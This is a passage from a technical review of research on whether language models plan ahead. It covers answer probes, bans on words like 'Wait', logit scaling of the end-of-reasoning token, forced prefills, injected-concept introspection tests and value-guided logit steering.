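After the first step, each model could answer fewer than 5 per cent of the problems it eventually solved. As with 17 × 24, the question may determine the answer, but the model still has to compute it, and it does much of that while writing. The test only measures what the model can say when interrupted, so it would miss an early choice of method. It may also underestimate what the model knows, because these models don't normally have to answer so abruptly. For arithmetic, though, it's strong evidence that prefill doesn't produce a finished answer.

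### The final answer or the next one mentioned

A model reasoning about several candidates names some that it later rejects. Just before each name, the residual stream must contain the information needed to produce it. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested whether probes meant to detect the final answer pick up this information instead. They used a synthetic puzzle with several candidates and took the position just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, if it hadn't yet named the right one. At that position, they trained one probe to predict the next name and another to predict the final answer.

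The first probe was right in 96.6 per cent of 353 cases, against a baseline of 23.4 per cent. The second was right in 22.1 per cent, barely above its baseline of 18.6. Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar result. In Qwen3.5-4B, a probe for the final answer performed at chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote that answer in its conclusion, and was right in 86 per cent of cases one token before. A researcher who trained only an answer probe and tested it only at that last position could easily conclude that the model had already chosen its answer, when the probe was mostly detecting the next word.

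Han and colleagues also replaced the layer-20 residual-stream state before one candidate's name with the state from before another's. The model then named the other candidate in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent when the replacement came from a random position. Although the edit strongly controlled the next word, it had almost no effect on the final answer, which changed in 0.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.3 per cent without any edit. The test was exploratory, and the edit left the cache of the earlier reasoning intact, so the model could still reach the original answer.

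The order reversed when Han and colleagues had Qwen3-8B reason about questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge. Their probe could draw on all the preceding positions. On 467 questions, it beat a constant guess by 63 percentage points when predicting the final answer but by only 23 when predicting the next option mentioned. It could predict the final answer even before the model had mentioned any option. When the model got a question wrong, the probe gave the model's answer in 80 per cent of cases and the correct one in 12 per cent, so the probe wasn't simply solving the questions itself.

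This is the best evidence here for a choice that exists before the model states it, but it comes from positions inside the reasoning, after prefill. In a separate test, Han and colleagues used a simpler probe to look for the answers to MMLU questions at the end of the prompt. It was right 26.6 per cent of the time, where chance was 25 per cent. The same probe did detect an artificial signal that they had added at a tenth of full strength, though it might miss an answer stored in some other form.

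Han and colleagues can't say what caused the reversal, since the model, task, positions and probe all changed. A plausible reason is that the puzzle requires several steps of deduction, while a model can often recall the answer to a knowledge question. The earlier results they review are similarly mixed. Boppana and colleagues (2026) read final answers early in the reasoning on easy MMLU questions, whereas Xu and colleagues (2026) could read precise answers only one or two steps before the end.

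### Answer positions in multiple-choice questions

When a model writes a multiple-choice question, it also has to choose where to put the correct answer. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, found that models don't spread correct answers evenly across the positions. Llama models often put them at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to put them at B, and nearly all the models underused D. A small neural network could predict the position from the residual stream at the question text, before the model had written any options. Its predictions were more accurate than random guessing or always naming the most common position.

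In the main probing experiment, the prompt asked for a set of questions with the correct answers balanced across A to D. If the model wrote several questions in one reply, the probe could again be forecasting, because the earlier answer positions would make the next one partly predictable. Training a classifier on only the earlier positions would test this.

Tang and colleagues then steered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from A to B, using a difference-of-means vector at a single token near the end of the question. At the greatest strength, 22.2 per cent of answers moved from A to B, compared with 8 to 10 per cent for random vectors of the same length. In one successful case, the question stayed the same and "Ecology" moved from the first option to the second. In another, "What is the world's largest desert?" became "What is the largest continent?", with Asia as option B. An edit near the end of a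 finished question can't change its fourth word, so this edit seems to have acted earlier than intended. The correct answer may have become B only as a side effect of changing the question's subject.

This edit had a narrow target but was again outside the prompt, because the model had generated the question itself. The experiment therefore can't show that prefill fixed the answer's position. It supports the weaker idea that a model leans somewhat towards a position before it writes the options. Even the best setting put fewer than a quarter of the answers in the intended position.

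### How far ahead the information reaches

How far ahead a model's state contains information depends on what the task requires. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Planning from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, trained small transformers on two artificial tasks. In one, the model continued sentences from an invented grammar. In the other, it received the connections of a graph and had to write a path from a start node to a goal. They compressed the model's activations on the prompt into a code Z, compressed the final-layer state at each generated token into another code Z′, and measured their mutual information:

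I(Z; Z′) = Σ p(z, z′) log [ p(z, z′) / (p(z) p(z′)) ]

This measure is zero if the codes are independent and rises the more information one contains about the other. In the grammar task, it fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In path-finding, it stayed high along the path, and for short paths the prompt contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. One explanation is that the model works backwards from the goal.

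These values measure association, so they could reflect a forecast as well as a plan. Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy that shared no nodes with them. When a model trained in the usual way wrote one correct path, the prompt state also contained information about the other, 7.6 times as much as about the decoy for short paths and 1.45 times as much for long ones. This is evidence against an early commitment, since the prompt state seems to have kept both solutions available until decoding followed one of them.

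In ordinary prose, the next paragraph can only partly be read in advance from a model's internal state. In *PARASCOPES*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover a paragraph from the residual stream of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at the paragraph break before it. One method put the saved state into an otherwise empty prompt and let the model write. The other trained a linear map from the state to a text embedding, a vector that a separate decoder turns back into words. Measured by similarity to the real paragraph, the methods scored 0.43 and 0.55 respectively. The state was therefore roughly as informative as the first five tokens of the real paragraph, which gave a model a score of 0.50. A model with no context scored 0.20, and rewriting the paragraph from the full preceding text scored 0.82.

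Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to decode an outline of the whole answer from the newline after the prompt, which is close to what the strong claim requires. 61 per cent of the decoded outlines at least loosely matched the answer's subject, but only 24 per cent contained even minimal matching detail. The prompt usually makes the subject evident, so the match in subject may only reflect a prediction from the topic.

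One test in Gemma-2-9B applied the first method at each token around the break between two paragraphs on different set topics, such as blockchain and then Mayan architecture. Over 20 pairs of topics, similarity to the second paragraph averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The method probably exaggerates the jump, because a model that resumes in the middle of a paragraph has to finish that paragraph before it can reach another topic.

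Prefill can determine what the second paragraph is about even if the jump comes late and no single state contains a plan for it. If the prompt names both topics, the keys and values at those words are in the cache from the start, and the model can attend to them when it reaches the break. A probe at the last prompt position would miss this, because it reads only one of the positions that later tokens can use.

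## What happens when words are banned, boosted or forced

Editing the output replaces a word but leaves the cached prompt unchanged, so how much the text changes depends on what the model writes after the new word. A ban is the simplest case because the model picks the replacement itself.

### Where the probability goes

Suppose a model is describing a house and can continue with "big", "large" or "tiny", whose logits are 4, 3 and 1. The softmax formula gives them probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. A ban on "big" removes its term from the sum, so the other probabilities grow in proportion:

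p′(w) = p(w) / (1 − p(banned token))

"Large" now has a probability of 0.88 and "tiny" 0.12. Both have grown by the same factor, about 3.4, so most of the freed probability has gone to the token that was already second. That token is often a near-synonym, because a context that favours "big" usually favours "large" too. The model still describes a big house 88 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent before the ban, but now it always uses "large" to do so.

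The ban also makes the opposite word more than three times as likely. Banning "large" too leaves only "tiny", which reverses the description. OpenAI's bans on "pot" and "time" likewise had different effects because only "pot" had a close substitute.

One formula covers bans, boosts and forced tokens. Let c be the token that someone edits and o any feature of the later text, such as whether the house is big. An edit to c at a single step changes only how often c occurs relative to the other tokens, so the effect is exactly

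change in P(o) = [p_b(c) − p(c)] × [P(o | c) − P(o | not c)]

where p_b(c) is the probability of c after the edit. This is 0 for a ban and 1 for a forced token. A boost falls in between: adding 2 to the logit of "tiny" raises its probability from 0.04 to 0.21. The second bracket measures how much the later text depends on whether the model picks c. For the ban on "big", the brackets are −0.71 and 0.12, so the house becomes only 8 points less likely to be big.

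If a text keeps its meaning when a word is banned, that is only weak evidence that the model planned the meaning. A model that chose each word without regard to later ones would still write "large" when it couldn't write "big".

### Banning the words that introduce a check

When a ban applies at every token, small effects can add up over a long text. Reasoning models are a good test of this because they often write "Wait", "Hmm" or "Alternatively" before they check a step or try another method. If the checking depended on those words, banning them would stop it.

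Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, banned about 30 words, including "I", "we" and "let", in two open reasoning models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Both models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained on text written by that stronger model. Another language model judged whether they checked or revised their reasoning in each response. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, when the 7B model had done so without the ban, it almost always still did so with it. In one GSM8K response, the model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the question and corrected its answer from 170 to 350.

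Yu and colleagues also tried instructing the model in the prompt to use formal language and avoid the listed words. On GSM8K, this moved many of the 7B model's responses from checking to not checking. On MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice benchmark, the instruction could make "wait" more frequent. The ban had removed the words but left the checking, so in this case the instruction, which acts upstream through the model's internal states, altered the behaviour more than the edit at the output did.

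To see whether these particular words mattered, Yu and colleagues also banned two other lists, one of random words and one of words that were about as frequent as the markers. The table shows how often the 7B model's first answer was correct, in per cent:

| Benchmark | No change | Markers banned | Equally frequent words banned | Random words banned | Instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
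| BIG-Bench Hard | 63.7 | 66.0 | 64.9 | 61.5 | 61.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 38.7 | 41.5 | 39.4 | 39.0 | 32.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 21.6 | 23.4 | 20.5 | 20.1 | 23.3 |
| GSM8K | 91.2 | 89.5 | 88.4 | 88.8 | 87.7 |

For GSM8K, the control ban covered equally frequent words, including "this", "then", "each", "total", "first" and "because". With all of them banned, the model still solved 88.4 per cent of the problems, less than 3 points below its normal score, so it evidently has many ways to phrase a calculation.

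The gains from banning the markers are less certain, because Yu and colleagues stopped every response at 4,096 tokens. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, the same 7B model normally writes about 13,800 tokens and gets 50.8 per cent right with a limit of around 32,000 (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*). Under the shorter limit it got only 21.6 per cent, presumably because many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. A ban that only shortened the reasoning could therefore raise the score by letting more responses finish. GSM8K is a fairer test, because responses there averaged about 1,500 tokens in Liu and colleagues' measurements, and the ban lowered the 7B model's accuracy on it by 1.7 points. The 1.5B model lost 3 points on GSM8K and 5 on AIME.

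### Bans that do shorten reasoning

Suppressing a broader list of words can reduce the amount of checking. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) describe their method, NoWait, in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. They collected frequent words from 32 runs of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and ended up with 17 keywords. They then lowered the logits of the tokens containing one of these words, except for accidental matches such as "Ohio", which contains "oh". Responses could run to 32,768 tokens, so the length limit mattered much less than in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

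On three sets of competition problems, QwQ-32B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Qwen3-32B wrote 13 to 31 per cent less under the ban. Changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of 6. On AIME 2025, for example, QwQ-32B's output fell from 15,240 tokens to 10,548, while its accuracy rose from 66.7 to 68.0 per cent. Accuracy differences of that size mean little with 30 problems and five runs, but the reduction in length is clear.

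The difference between the two lists of banned words helps explain why this ban had a visible effect. NoWait also blocks "but", "however", "another", "check" and "verify", which Yu and colleagues did not ban, so it removes some of the substitutes for a banned word. The model still did some checking. In one example, Qwen3-32B originally worked through essentially the same algebra five times. Under the ban, it discarded an invalid solution once and verified the remaining one once. This is compatible with Yu and colleagues' finding, because their judge recorded only whether a response contained any checking, so one check counted the same as five.

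The ban lowered the accuracy of the 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 by more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025, while the 32-billion-parameter version roughly maintained its accuracy. Wang, Feng and colleagues attribute this to training, since the smaller models learned by distillation and the largest by reinforcement learning. But the models also differ in size, so the comparison can't show whether training or size explains the result. Where accuracy fell, the model apparently didn't find an adequate substitute for the banned words.

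Liu and colleagues looked more closely at when a substitute exists by restarting the model many times from points where it had begun a check. They compared checks that only confirmed a correct step with all other checks. Before the other, useful checks, nearly all of the model's most likely words led to checking. If it didn't write "Wait", it wrote "Let me double-check" or something similar. Before a check that only confirmed a correct step, the model was less sure of its next word, and some of the alternatives continued the solution without checking.

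The formula's second bracket is small where the other words also lead to a check, so banning "Wait" changes little there. Where the other words don't lead to a check, the bracket is large and the ban removes the check. Liu and colleagues therefore banned "Wait" and "wait" only when their probability was below a threshold. At the best threshold for each of five models, this shortened responses by 8.4 to 18.7 per cent and changed average accuracy by less than 1 point. They chose these thresholds after seeing the results, so the figures somewhat overstate how well the method works.

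The reduction in length depended on the threshold. At 0.1, the method removed only very unlikely instances of "Wait", and length hardly changed in most of the models. In the 7B model it rose by 1.8 per cent. Most of the reduction came at thresholds of 0.7 or 0.9, where the ban also removed instances that the model would quite probably have written.

These bans give useful control over the length of the reasoning because checks are optional at many points and the model has other reasonable ways to continue. Their effects don't suggest that the model returns to a fixed length once the usual words are removed.

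### Scaling the token that ends the reasoning

A model stops reasoning when it writes a closing marker, so changing the logit of that token seems an obvious way to control the length of the reasoning. Sheng and colleagues could predict this length from the prompt. They compared editing the logit with using their steering vector, one of the few direct comparisons between the two kinds of intervention.

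On a test of predicting what a program prints, the 7B model used 1,626 reasoning tokens without steering. Across nine strengths of the steering vector, reasoning length rose at every step, from 281 tokens at the most negative to 4,688 at the most positive. Accuracy was 62 per cent at the most negative strength, 79 per cent without steering and 81 per cent at the most positive. On mathematics problems, steering changed the length of the reasoning but left the length of the final answer about the same.

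For the output edit, they multiplied the closing marker's logit by 2 or by 0.8 at every step. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the results were:

| Model | Reasoning tokens, ×0.8 | Unchanged | ×2 | Accuracy (%), ×0.8 | Unchanged | ×2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 16,159 | 4,317 | 4,446 | 0.2 | 82.8 | 82.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11,309 | 3,393 | 1,013 | 0.0 | 92.2 | 56.2 |
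| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 15,914 | 3,149 | 3,267 | 0.2 | 93.4 | 94.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 6,963 | 3,029 | 3,038 | 0.0 | 94.1 | 95.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 16,256 | 3,690 | 3,624 | 0.0 | 95.9 | 95.5 |

Doubling the logit barely affected four of the five models. Multiplying it by 0.8 kept all of them from finishing normally, and they produced one or two answer tokens on average.

This doesn't establish that steering's effect on the logit is a result of planning, as Sheng and colleagues argue, because multiplying a logit is a crude edit. Multiplying it by γ is the same as adding

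b = (γ − 1)·z

so the size of the push depends on the logit itself. Suppose, for illustration, that the marker's logit is 30 when the reasoning is complete and near 0 in the middle of a calculation. Doubling it then adds 30 where the marker was almost certain anyway, and next to nothing elsewhere. Multiplying by 0.8 subtracts 6 just when the marker is due, which divides its odds by about 400. This would produce the pattern in most rows of the table whether or not the model had planned a length.

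The effect of multiplying a logit also depends on the overall level of the logits, which doesn't affect the model's predictions. For example, logits of 4, 3 and 1 give the same probabilities as 14, 13 and 11, because adding 10 to every logit changes nothing. But multiplying the first logit by 0.8 lowers its token's probability from 0.71 to 0.52 in the first set and to 0.13 in the second. Adding a tuned constant to that logit instead has the same effect in both sets.

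The 7B model behaved differently when the logit was doubled. It closed its reasoning after about 1,000 tokens, but its average answer grew from 386 tokens to 5,795. The model may have routed around the change by continuing its reasoning in the answer. The averages would also fit if some answers had simply run on to the overall limit of 16,384 tokens. If 36 per cent had done so and the rest had been of normal length, the mean would be about 5,800 tokens. Accuracy fell by 36 points, as one would expect if those answers were the ones that failed. Reading the answers would show which explanation is right.

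The vector also acted at every layer and position, and Sheng and colleagues tried it at many strengths, whereas the output edit changed a single score by one of two factors. A fair test would measure how much steering changes the closing marker's logit at each step, then add the same amounts in an unsteered run. If the reasoning was then as long as under steering, the change in the marker's logit would be enough to explain the effect on length. If the length matched but accuracy was worse, steering would also be changing what the model does with the extra or missing tokens.

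Their other argument, based on the raised logits of words such as "Wait", is weak because the increases were so small. At the strongest positive setting, the logit of "Wait" rose by about 0.00000009, which has no practical effect on its probability. The logit of "Alright" rose by 0.006. Steering clearly controls the length of reasoning in these models, but this comparison can't show that a good output edit would fail to do so.

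### Openings that go against a preference

When a token is banned, the model still selects the replacement, but forcing a token fixes the output at that step. The model can then counteract the forced text only by retracting it later.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. ("Prefill" here means text that someone inserts into the model's own turn, not the phase in which the model processes the prompt.) They wrote 1,527 harmless questions with two options, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in seven wordings. They then started the model's answer with an argument for the other option, broke it off mid-sentence and let the model continue.

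When the forced text took the form of reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the forced position in 48.6 per cent of cases, including those where it only hedged. In one example, the forced reasoning praised the scale and polish of blockbusters, but the model went on to describe its memories of smaller games and chose indie games.

Afterwards they asked the model whether someone had inserted part of its earlier text. It said yes in about 35 per cent of the cases with opposing reasoning, and never when the text was its own. In 25 per cent of all cases, or about half of those in which it returned to its own preference, it did so without recognising the insertion. When they forced the first 25 words or so of the answer itself, the model more often recognised the text as foreign but followed it anyway (28 per cent of cases) than abandoned it without recognising it (12 per cent).

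A mismatch in style mainly affected whether the model called the text foreign, while a mismatch with the model's preference mainly affected whether it changed course. Across the eight models in the main comparison, the odds of moving away from the forced position were 6.5 to 32 times as high when the text argued against the model's preference as when it argued for it. Noticing something odd can't alone explain this difference.

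This is the clearest evidence here that a model can keep its answer despite text it has been forced to write. The researchers had selected questions on which the model's answer was unusually stable, which made this result more likely. Even so, in just over half of the cases with forced reasoning, the model ended up with the position in that reasoning, which would count as successful steering for many purposes.

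A reversal also does not show that the model had formed a plan before the forced text. As in the couplet experiments, the model can go back to the prompt, and here it can use it to work out its preference again. To distinguish these explanations, one has to change the model's earlier internal state while keeping the text the same.

### What a forced token leaves unchanged

A forced token has the same input embedding as a sampled one, but the model can still detect a difference. At the position before the forced token, the model has already predicted the next token, and the upper layers' keys and values there contain traces of that computation. If the model gave the forced token a very low probability, later positions can detect the mismatch.

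G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found such a signal and showed that it affects what the model does next. They measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities:

H = −Σ p(w) log p(w)

Entropy is zero when the model gives one token all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads more evenly across tokens. With natural logarithms, it is 0.71 for the house example before the ban. Instruction-trained models had lower entropy on their own replies than on another model's replies to the same prompts. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 in those with about 70 billion. An internal representation tracked how surprising the latest token was. It accounted for part of the difference, and changing it changed the entropy.

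They also gave models open-ended prompts that many topics would suit. Instruction-trained models had largely narrowed down the topic before the first token of the reply, while models without that training had not. When the researchers forced an opening on a different topic, entropy rose, so the earlier choice of topic still had an effect after the forced words. But the rise doesn't show that the model returned to its original topic, because a model that continues on the new topic with less confidence about each word would give the same result. It also doesn't reliably identify forced text, since ordinary sampling can produce a surprising token by chance.

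In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) changed the earlier state directly. He showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but forced a random word, such as "bread", as the answer. In the next turn, he asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally, the model apologised and called the word an accident.

He then repeated the conversation with the same visible text, but added a vector for "bread" to the residual stream at the tokens of the original sentence, before the forced word. To get the vector, he recorded the model's activations just before it replied to prompts asking it to talk about bread, then subtracted the average for other words. With the vector added, the model often accepted "bread" as intended and made up a reason why the word had occurred to it.

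The experiment covered 50 pairs of sentences and words, and three controls narrow down the explanation:

- A vector for a different random word separates the effect of a matching concept from that of any disturbance.
- Adding the matching vector only after the forced word, while the model processed the question about it, didn't have a similar effect.
- Lindsey also checked whether the model could still copy out the original sentence, in case the vector had overwritten its reading of the text.

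The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and in Opus 4.1 it peaked in a layer slightly past the middle. The size of the effect should be interpreted with some caution because Lindsey counted how often the model apologised, and didn't count a response as an apology if the model first claimed the word and then backed away from its own explanation.

### Does the model know what was injected?

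One interpretation is that the model looks up what it had intended to say and compares this with what it said. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, give reasons to doubt that models have such detailed access to their own states. They studied a related test, in which a researcher injects a concept and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. Lindsey had run the same test on Claude Opus 4.1, which noticed and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the best setting and gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

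Lederman and Mahowald tested two very large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, on 821 concepts. The models often reported that a concept had been injected but named the wrong one. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple". When the researchers stopped steering at the end of the prompt, Qwen still reported injections about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection was in the middle or later layers. The researchers conclude that the models detect something unusual without identifying it, and that the correct names come mostly from steering that continues while the model replies.

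Some of the "yes" answers may not reflect detection. At one of the settings where the test worked best, the steered Qwen model also agreed 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than this, so a general tendency to say yes explains only part of the result.

The criticism doesn't apply directly to the forced words, where Lindsey's result depended on a match between the injected concept and the word. If the model registered only that something unusual had happened, a vector for an unrelated word should have worked too. The two findings would still be compatible if adding the "bread" vector made "bread" a more likely answer at the position where Lindsey forced it, and so less surprising. The strength of a surprise signal would then depend on whether the word matched the earlier state, even if the signal carried no information about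 bread. However, G. and Lindsey found that when a model is asked outright whether someone forced its text, it uses a different mechanism from the one that changes its entropy, and only just before it answers. Surprise at the forced word may therefore not be the whole explanation.

Direct evidence also shows that the cache keeps some of the content. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected one of nine concepts into the first turn only, and could recover up to 1.66 bits about which one it was from the model's later predictions. Perfect identification would take log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. Lederman and Mahowald reply that such information can influence the output without the model recognising it as an injected thought. Their distinction matters for whether models can introspect, but much less for control, which only requires that the earlier state change what the model writes later.

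In the forced-word experiment, that later text was the model's account of its own answer. Lindsey didn't test whether the model would have gone on to write about bread. To measure how often a model routes around a forced word, one could force the word in the middle of a story, with and without the matching vector at earlier positions, and count how often the model drops the subject afterward. If it dropped the subject less often with the vector, the unchanged earlier state would be part of the reason forced words fail to steer. The comparison would also need a run with the vector alone, since models can recover from edits to the residual stream too.

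## When output edits do steer

Most of the bans, boosts and forced tokens described so far made the same change whatever the model was writing about, but a logit edit can instead be recomputed at every step. In principle, such an edit can match the effect of any edit to the residual stream, and several methods come close enough to steer well.

### What logit edits can reach

Besides copying a steered model, logit edits can make a model follow any distribution Q over whole texts, such as the stories it would write if all of them ended happily. For each beginning s, the sum of Q over all texts that start with s is the probability of that beginning. By the chain rule of probability, dividing the sum for "s followed by token w" by the sum for s gives the next-token probability Q(w | s), which a logit edit can impose on the model.

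Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) show in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that this correspondence is one to one, so every distribution over texts has exactly one set of next-token distributions. Output edits can produce any text except those with probability zero. The softmax never gives a token zero probability, but many programs give zero probability to all but the most likely tokens when they sample.

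Finding the right edit is much harder than proving that it exists. In general, converting a score for whole texts into next-token logits takes a number of steps that grows like V^T, where V is the vocabulary size and T is the maximum length. With the vocabulary of gpt-oss-120b and texts of only ten tokens, that is about 10⁵³ steps, so practical methods have to approximate.

### The ideal edit for a given goal

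Suppose the goal is a high score r(y) for the finished text y. Pursuing the score alone is risky. As *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) points out, a search for the highest score can end in unnatural text that the model would hardly ever write but that happens to score well. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty for departing from the model:

maximise E_Q[r(y)] − τ · KL(Q ‖ P), where KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(y) log [Q(y) / P(y)]

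The KL divergence is zero when Q equals P, and it grows as Q favours texts that are unlikely under P. The constant τ sets the weight of the penalty. The best Q multiplies each text's original probability by a factor that depends on its score:

Q(y) ∝ P(y) · exp(r(y)/τ)

To turn this into a rule for single tokens, add up Q over all texts that begin with s and continue with w. The sum is proportional to P(s) · P(w | s) · Z(s, w), where

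Z(s, w) = average of exp(r(y)/τ) over the model's own continuations of s and w

P(s) is the same for every candidate w, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. This leaves

Q(w | s) ∝ P(w | s) · Z(s, w), or as a logit edit, b(w) = log Z(s, w)

*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) gives this derivation in full. The ideal edit adds to each token's logit the logarithm of that token's expected future value. This expectation is over continuations from the unedited model, even though the same rule also edits the later steps.

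### A story that should end in a shipwreck

A story with two choices illustrates the rule. The model sets the opening in a city (A) with probability 0.9 or at sea (B) with probability 0.1. A city story ends in a shipwreck with probability 0.1, and a sea story with probability 0.8. Overall, 17 per cent of stories end in a shipwreck (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17).

Someone wants a shipwreck every time, but otherwise wants the stories the model would naturally write. This is the special case where exp(r/τ) is 1 for a story with a shipwreck and 0 for any other, so Z is simply the probability of a shipwreck. The ideal edit raises the logit of B relative to A by

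ln 0.8 − ln 0.1 = ln 8 ≈ 2.08

The odds of B against A rise from 1:9 to 8:9, and its probability from 0.10 to 0.47. A cruder edit would leave the story alone until the last step and force the shipwreck there. The table compares the two, and also an edit to the opening alone:

| Edit | Opens at sea | Ends in a shipwreck | KL divergence from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Add ln 8 to B at the opening only | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
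| Force the ending at the last step only | 0.10 | 1.00 | 2.09 |
| Ideal edit at both steps | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.77 |

Forcing the ending always produces a shipwreck, but nine out of ten of these stories are set in a city, and the model would rarely have ended those with one. This mismatch makes the KL divergence larger. In a longer story, the ideal edit would also change the sentences between the opening and the ending, so that characters who start in the city reach a harbour in time. Raising the logits of rhyming words only at the end of a line has the same weakness as forcing the shipwreck.

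When output edits fail, it is usually because they were chosen without regard to what follows each token. For example, software that forces a model to write in a fixed format often blocks the tokens that would immediately break the format at each step, but doesn't check whether the remaining ones lead to sensible text. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) got more coherent texts under such constraints with a method that can go back and erase tokens.

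The formula also shows where a logit edit can't help. Suppose the model almost always writes a happy ending, so that a shipwreck follows either opening with probability 0.001. Log Z is then the same for A and B, so the ideal edit at the opening is zero. The model routes around any edit there, almost always reaching a happy ending whichever token someone picks. The ideal edits at later steps could still produce a shipwreck, but the KL divergence would be at least 6.9, and someone estimating Z would have to sample about a thousand stories to see one shipwreck. An output edit can fail because it was badly chosen or because the model rarely produces the intended result, and estimating Z helps to tell these cases apart.

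### Estimating where each token leads

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes three ways to estimate future value. The first is to let the model complete the text many times and average the results. The other two train a second model, either to predict the final result from an unfinished text or to score the individual steps of a solution. Sampling gives an unbiased estimate but is slow, because each candidate token needs many completions. Trained models are faster, but they may give a promising beginning a low score.

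Small errors in these estimates can add up over a long text. Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate this with a model that writes the letters a, b and c at random, when the goal is a text without c. With exact values, the edited model writes a and b equally often. If the estimate is 10 per cent too high whenever the latest letter is a, the model picks a in 52.4 per cent of cases, which hardly matters for one letter. But over 1,000 letters it writes about 524 a's instead of 500, a shift of one and a half standard deviations, so the texts as a whole differ clearly from the intended ones.

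In their other, more drastic example, the model writes zeros and ones and the goal favours ones, so the ideal edit would raise the frequency of ones from 50 to 73 per cent. If the estimated value arrives one step late, it is the same for both candidates, and the edit has no effect. But the late value still shows whether the previous choice was a good one, so Rohatgi and colleagues let their method erase tokens. It moves back and forth along the text at random, with probabilities that depend on the estimated values, and they prove that this prevents a broad class of errors from growing with the length of the text.

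Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, compared several estimates in real models. They steered two small base models towards answers that a reward model scores highly. (A reward model is a network that rates answers, usually trained on human preferences.) At each step, they added β·V to the logits of the most likely tokens, where V is the estimated score of the finished answer and β a constant. The estimates came from three sources:

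- ARGS, an earlier method, applies the reward model to the unfinished answer as if it were complete.
- Transfer Q*, another earlier method, looks several tokens ahead before scoring.
- Hu and colleagues trained a second language model, as large as the steered one, on finished answers and their scores.

The table shows the average reward on 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions. Higher is better.

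| Model and prompts | No steering | ARGS | Transfer Q* | Trained value model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests | −6.5 | −3.5 | −4.5 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, instructions | 1.8 | −9.6 | −2.9 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, harmful requests | −21.2 | −17.3 | −18.4 | −3.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instructions | −18.0 | −18.1 | −18.7 | −8.5 |

On ordinary instructions, ARGS made Qwen3's answers much worse than they were without steering, as expected, because it judges partial answers by a standard meant for complete ones. Transfer Q* looks ahead, but it also lowered the reward. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the high variance of its estimates, so looking ahead is not enough if the estimates are noisy.

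Their own method worked best when they edited only some of the tokens, usually between 20 and 80 per cent, at positions where the entropy of the next-token probabilities was high. Editing the same share of randomly chosen positions worked less well. Where one token already has nearly all the probability, an edit can help little, but an error in the value estimate can still do harm.

With edits at 20 to 40 per cent of token positions, the Qwen3 base models matched or beat their instruction-tuned versions on most benchmarks of harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. Llama base models caught up on harmlessness but not on helpfulness or honesty, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the base models' poor fluency. The reward model that judged the answers was related to the one used in training, which could favour the method, but the main trends held when GPT-4o was the judge. Safe and unsafe answers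 to a harmful request usually differ in content, so these output edits presumably changed content as well as wording.

### Attributes that depend on word choice

For some goals, a much simpler edit is enough. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, steered reading level, politeness and toxicity with a table of word statistics and no additional trained model. For reading level, they used news articles that exist in elementary, intermediate and advanced versions. Each token w gets a score for each level:

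score(w) = (log-odds of w in texts at that level − log-odds of w in the other texts) / standard error

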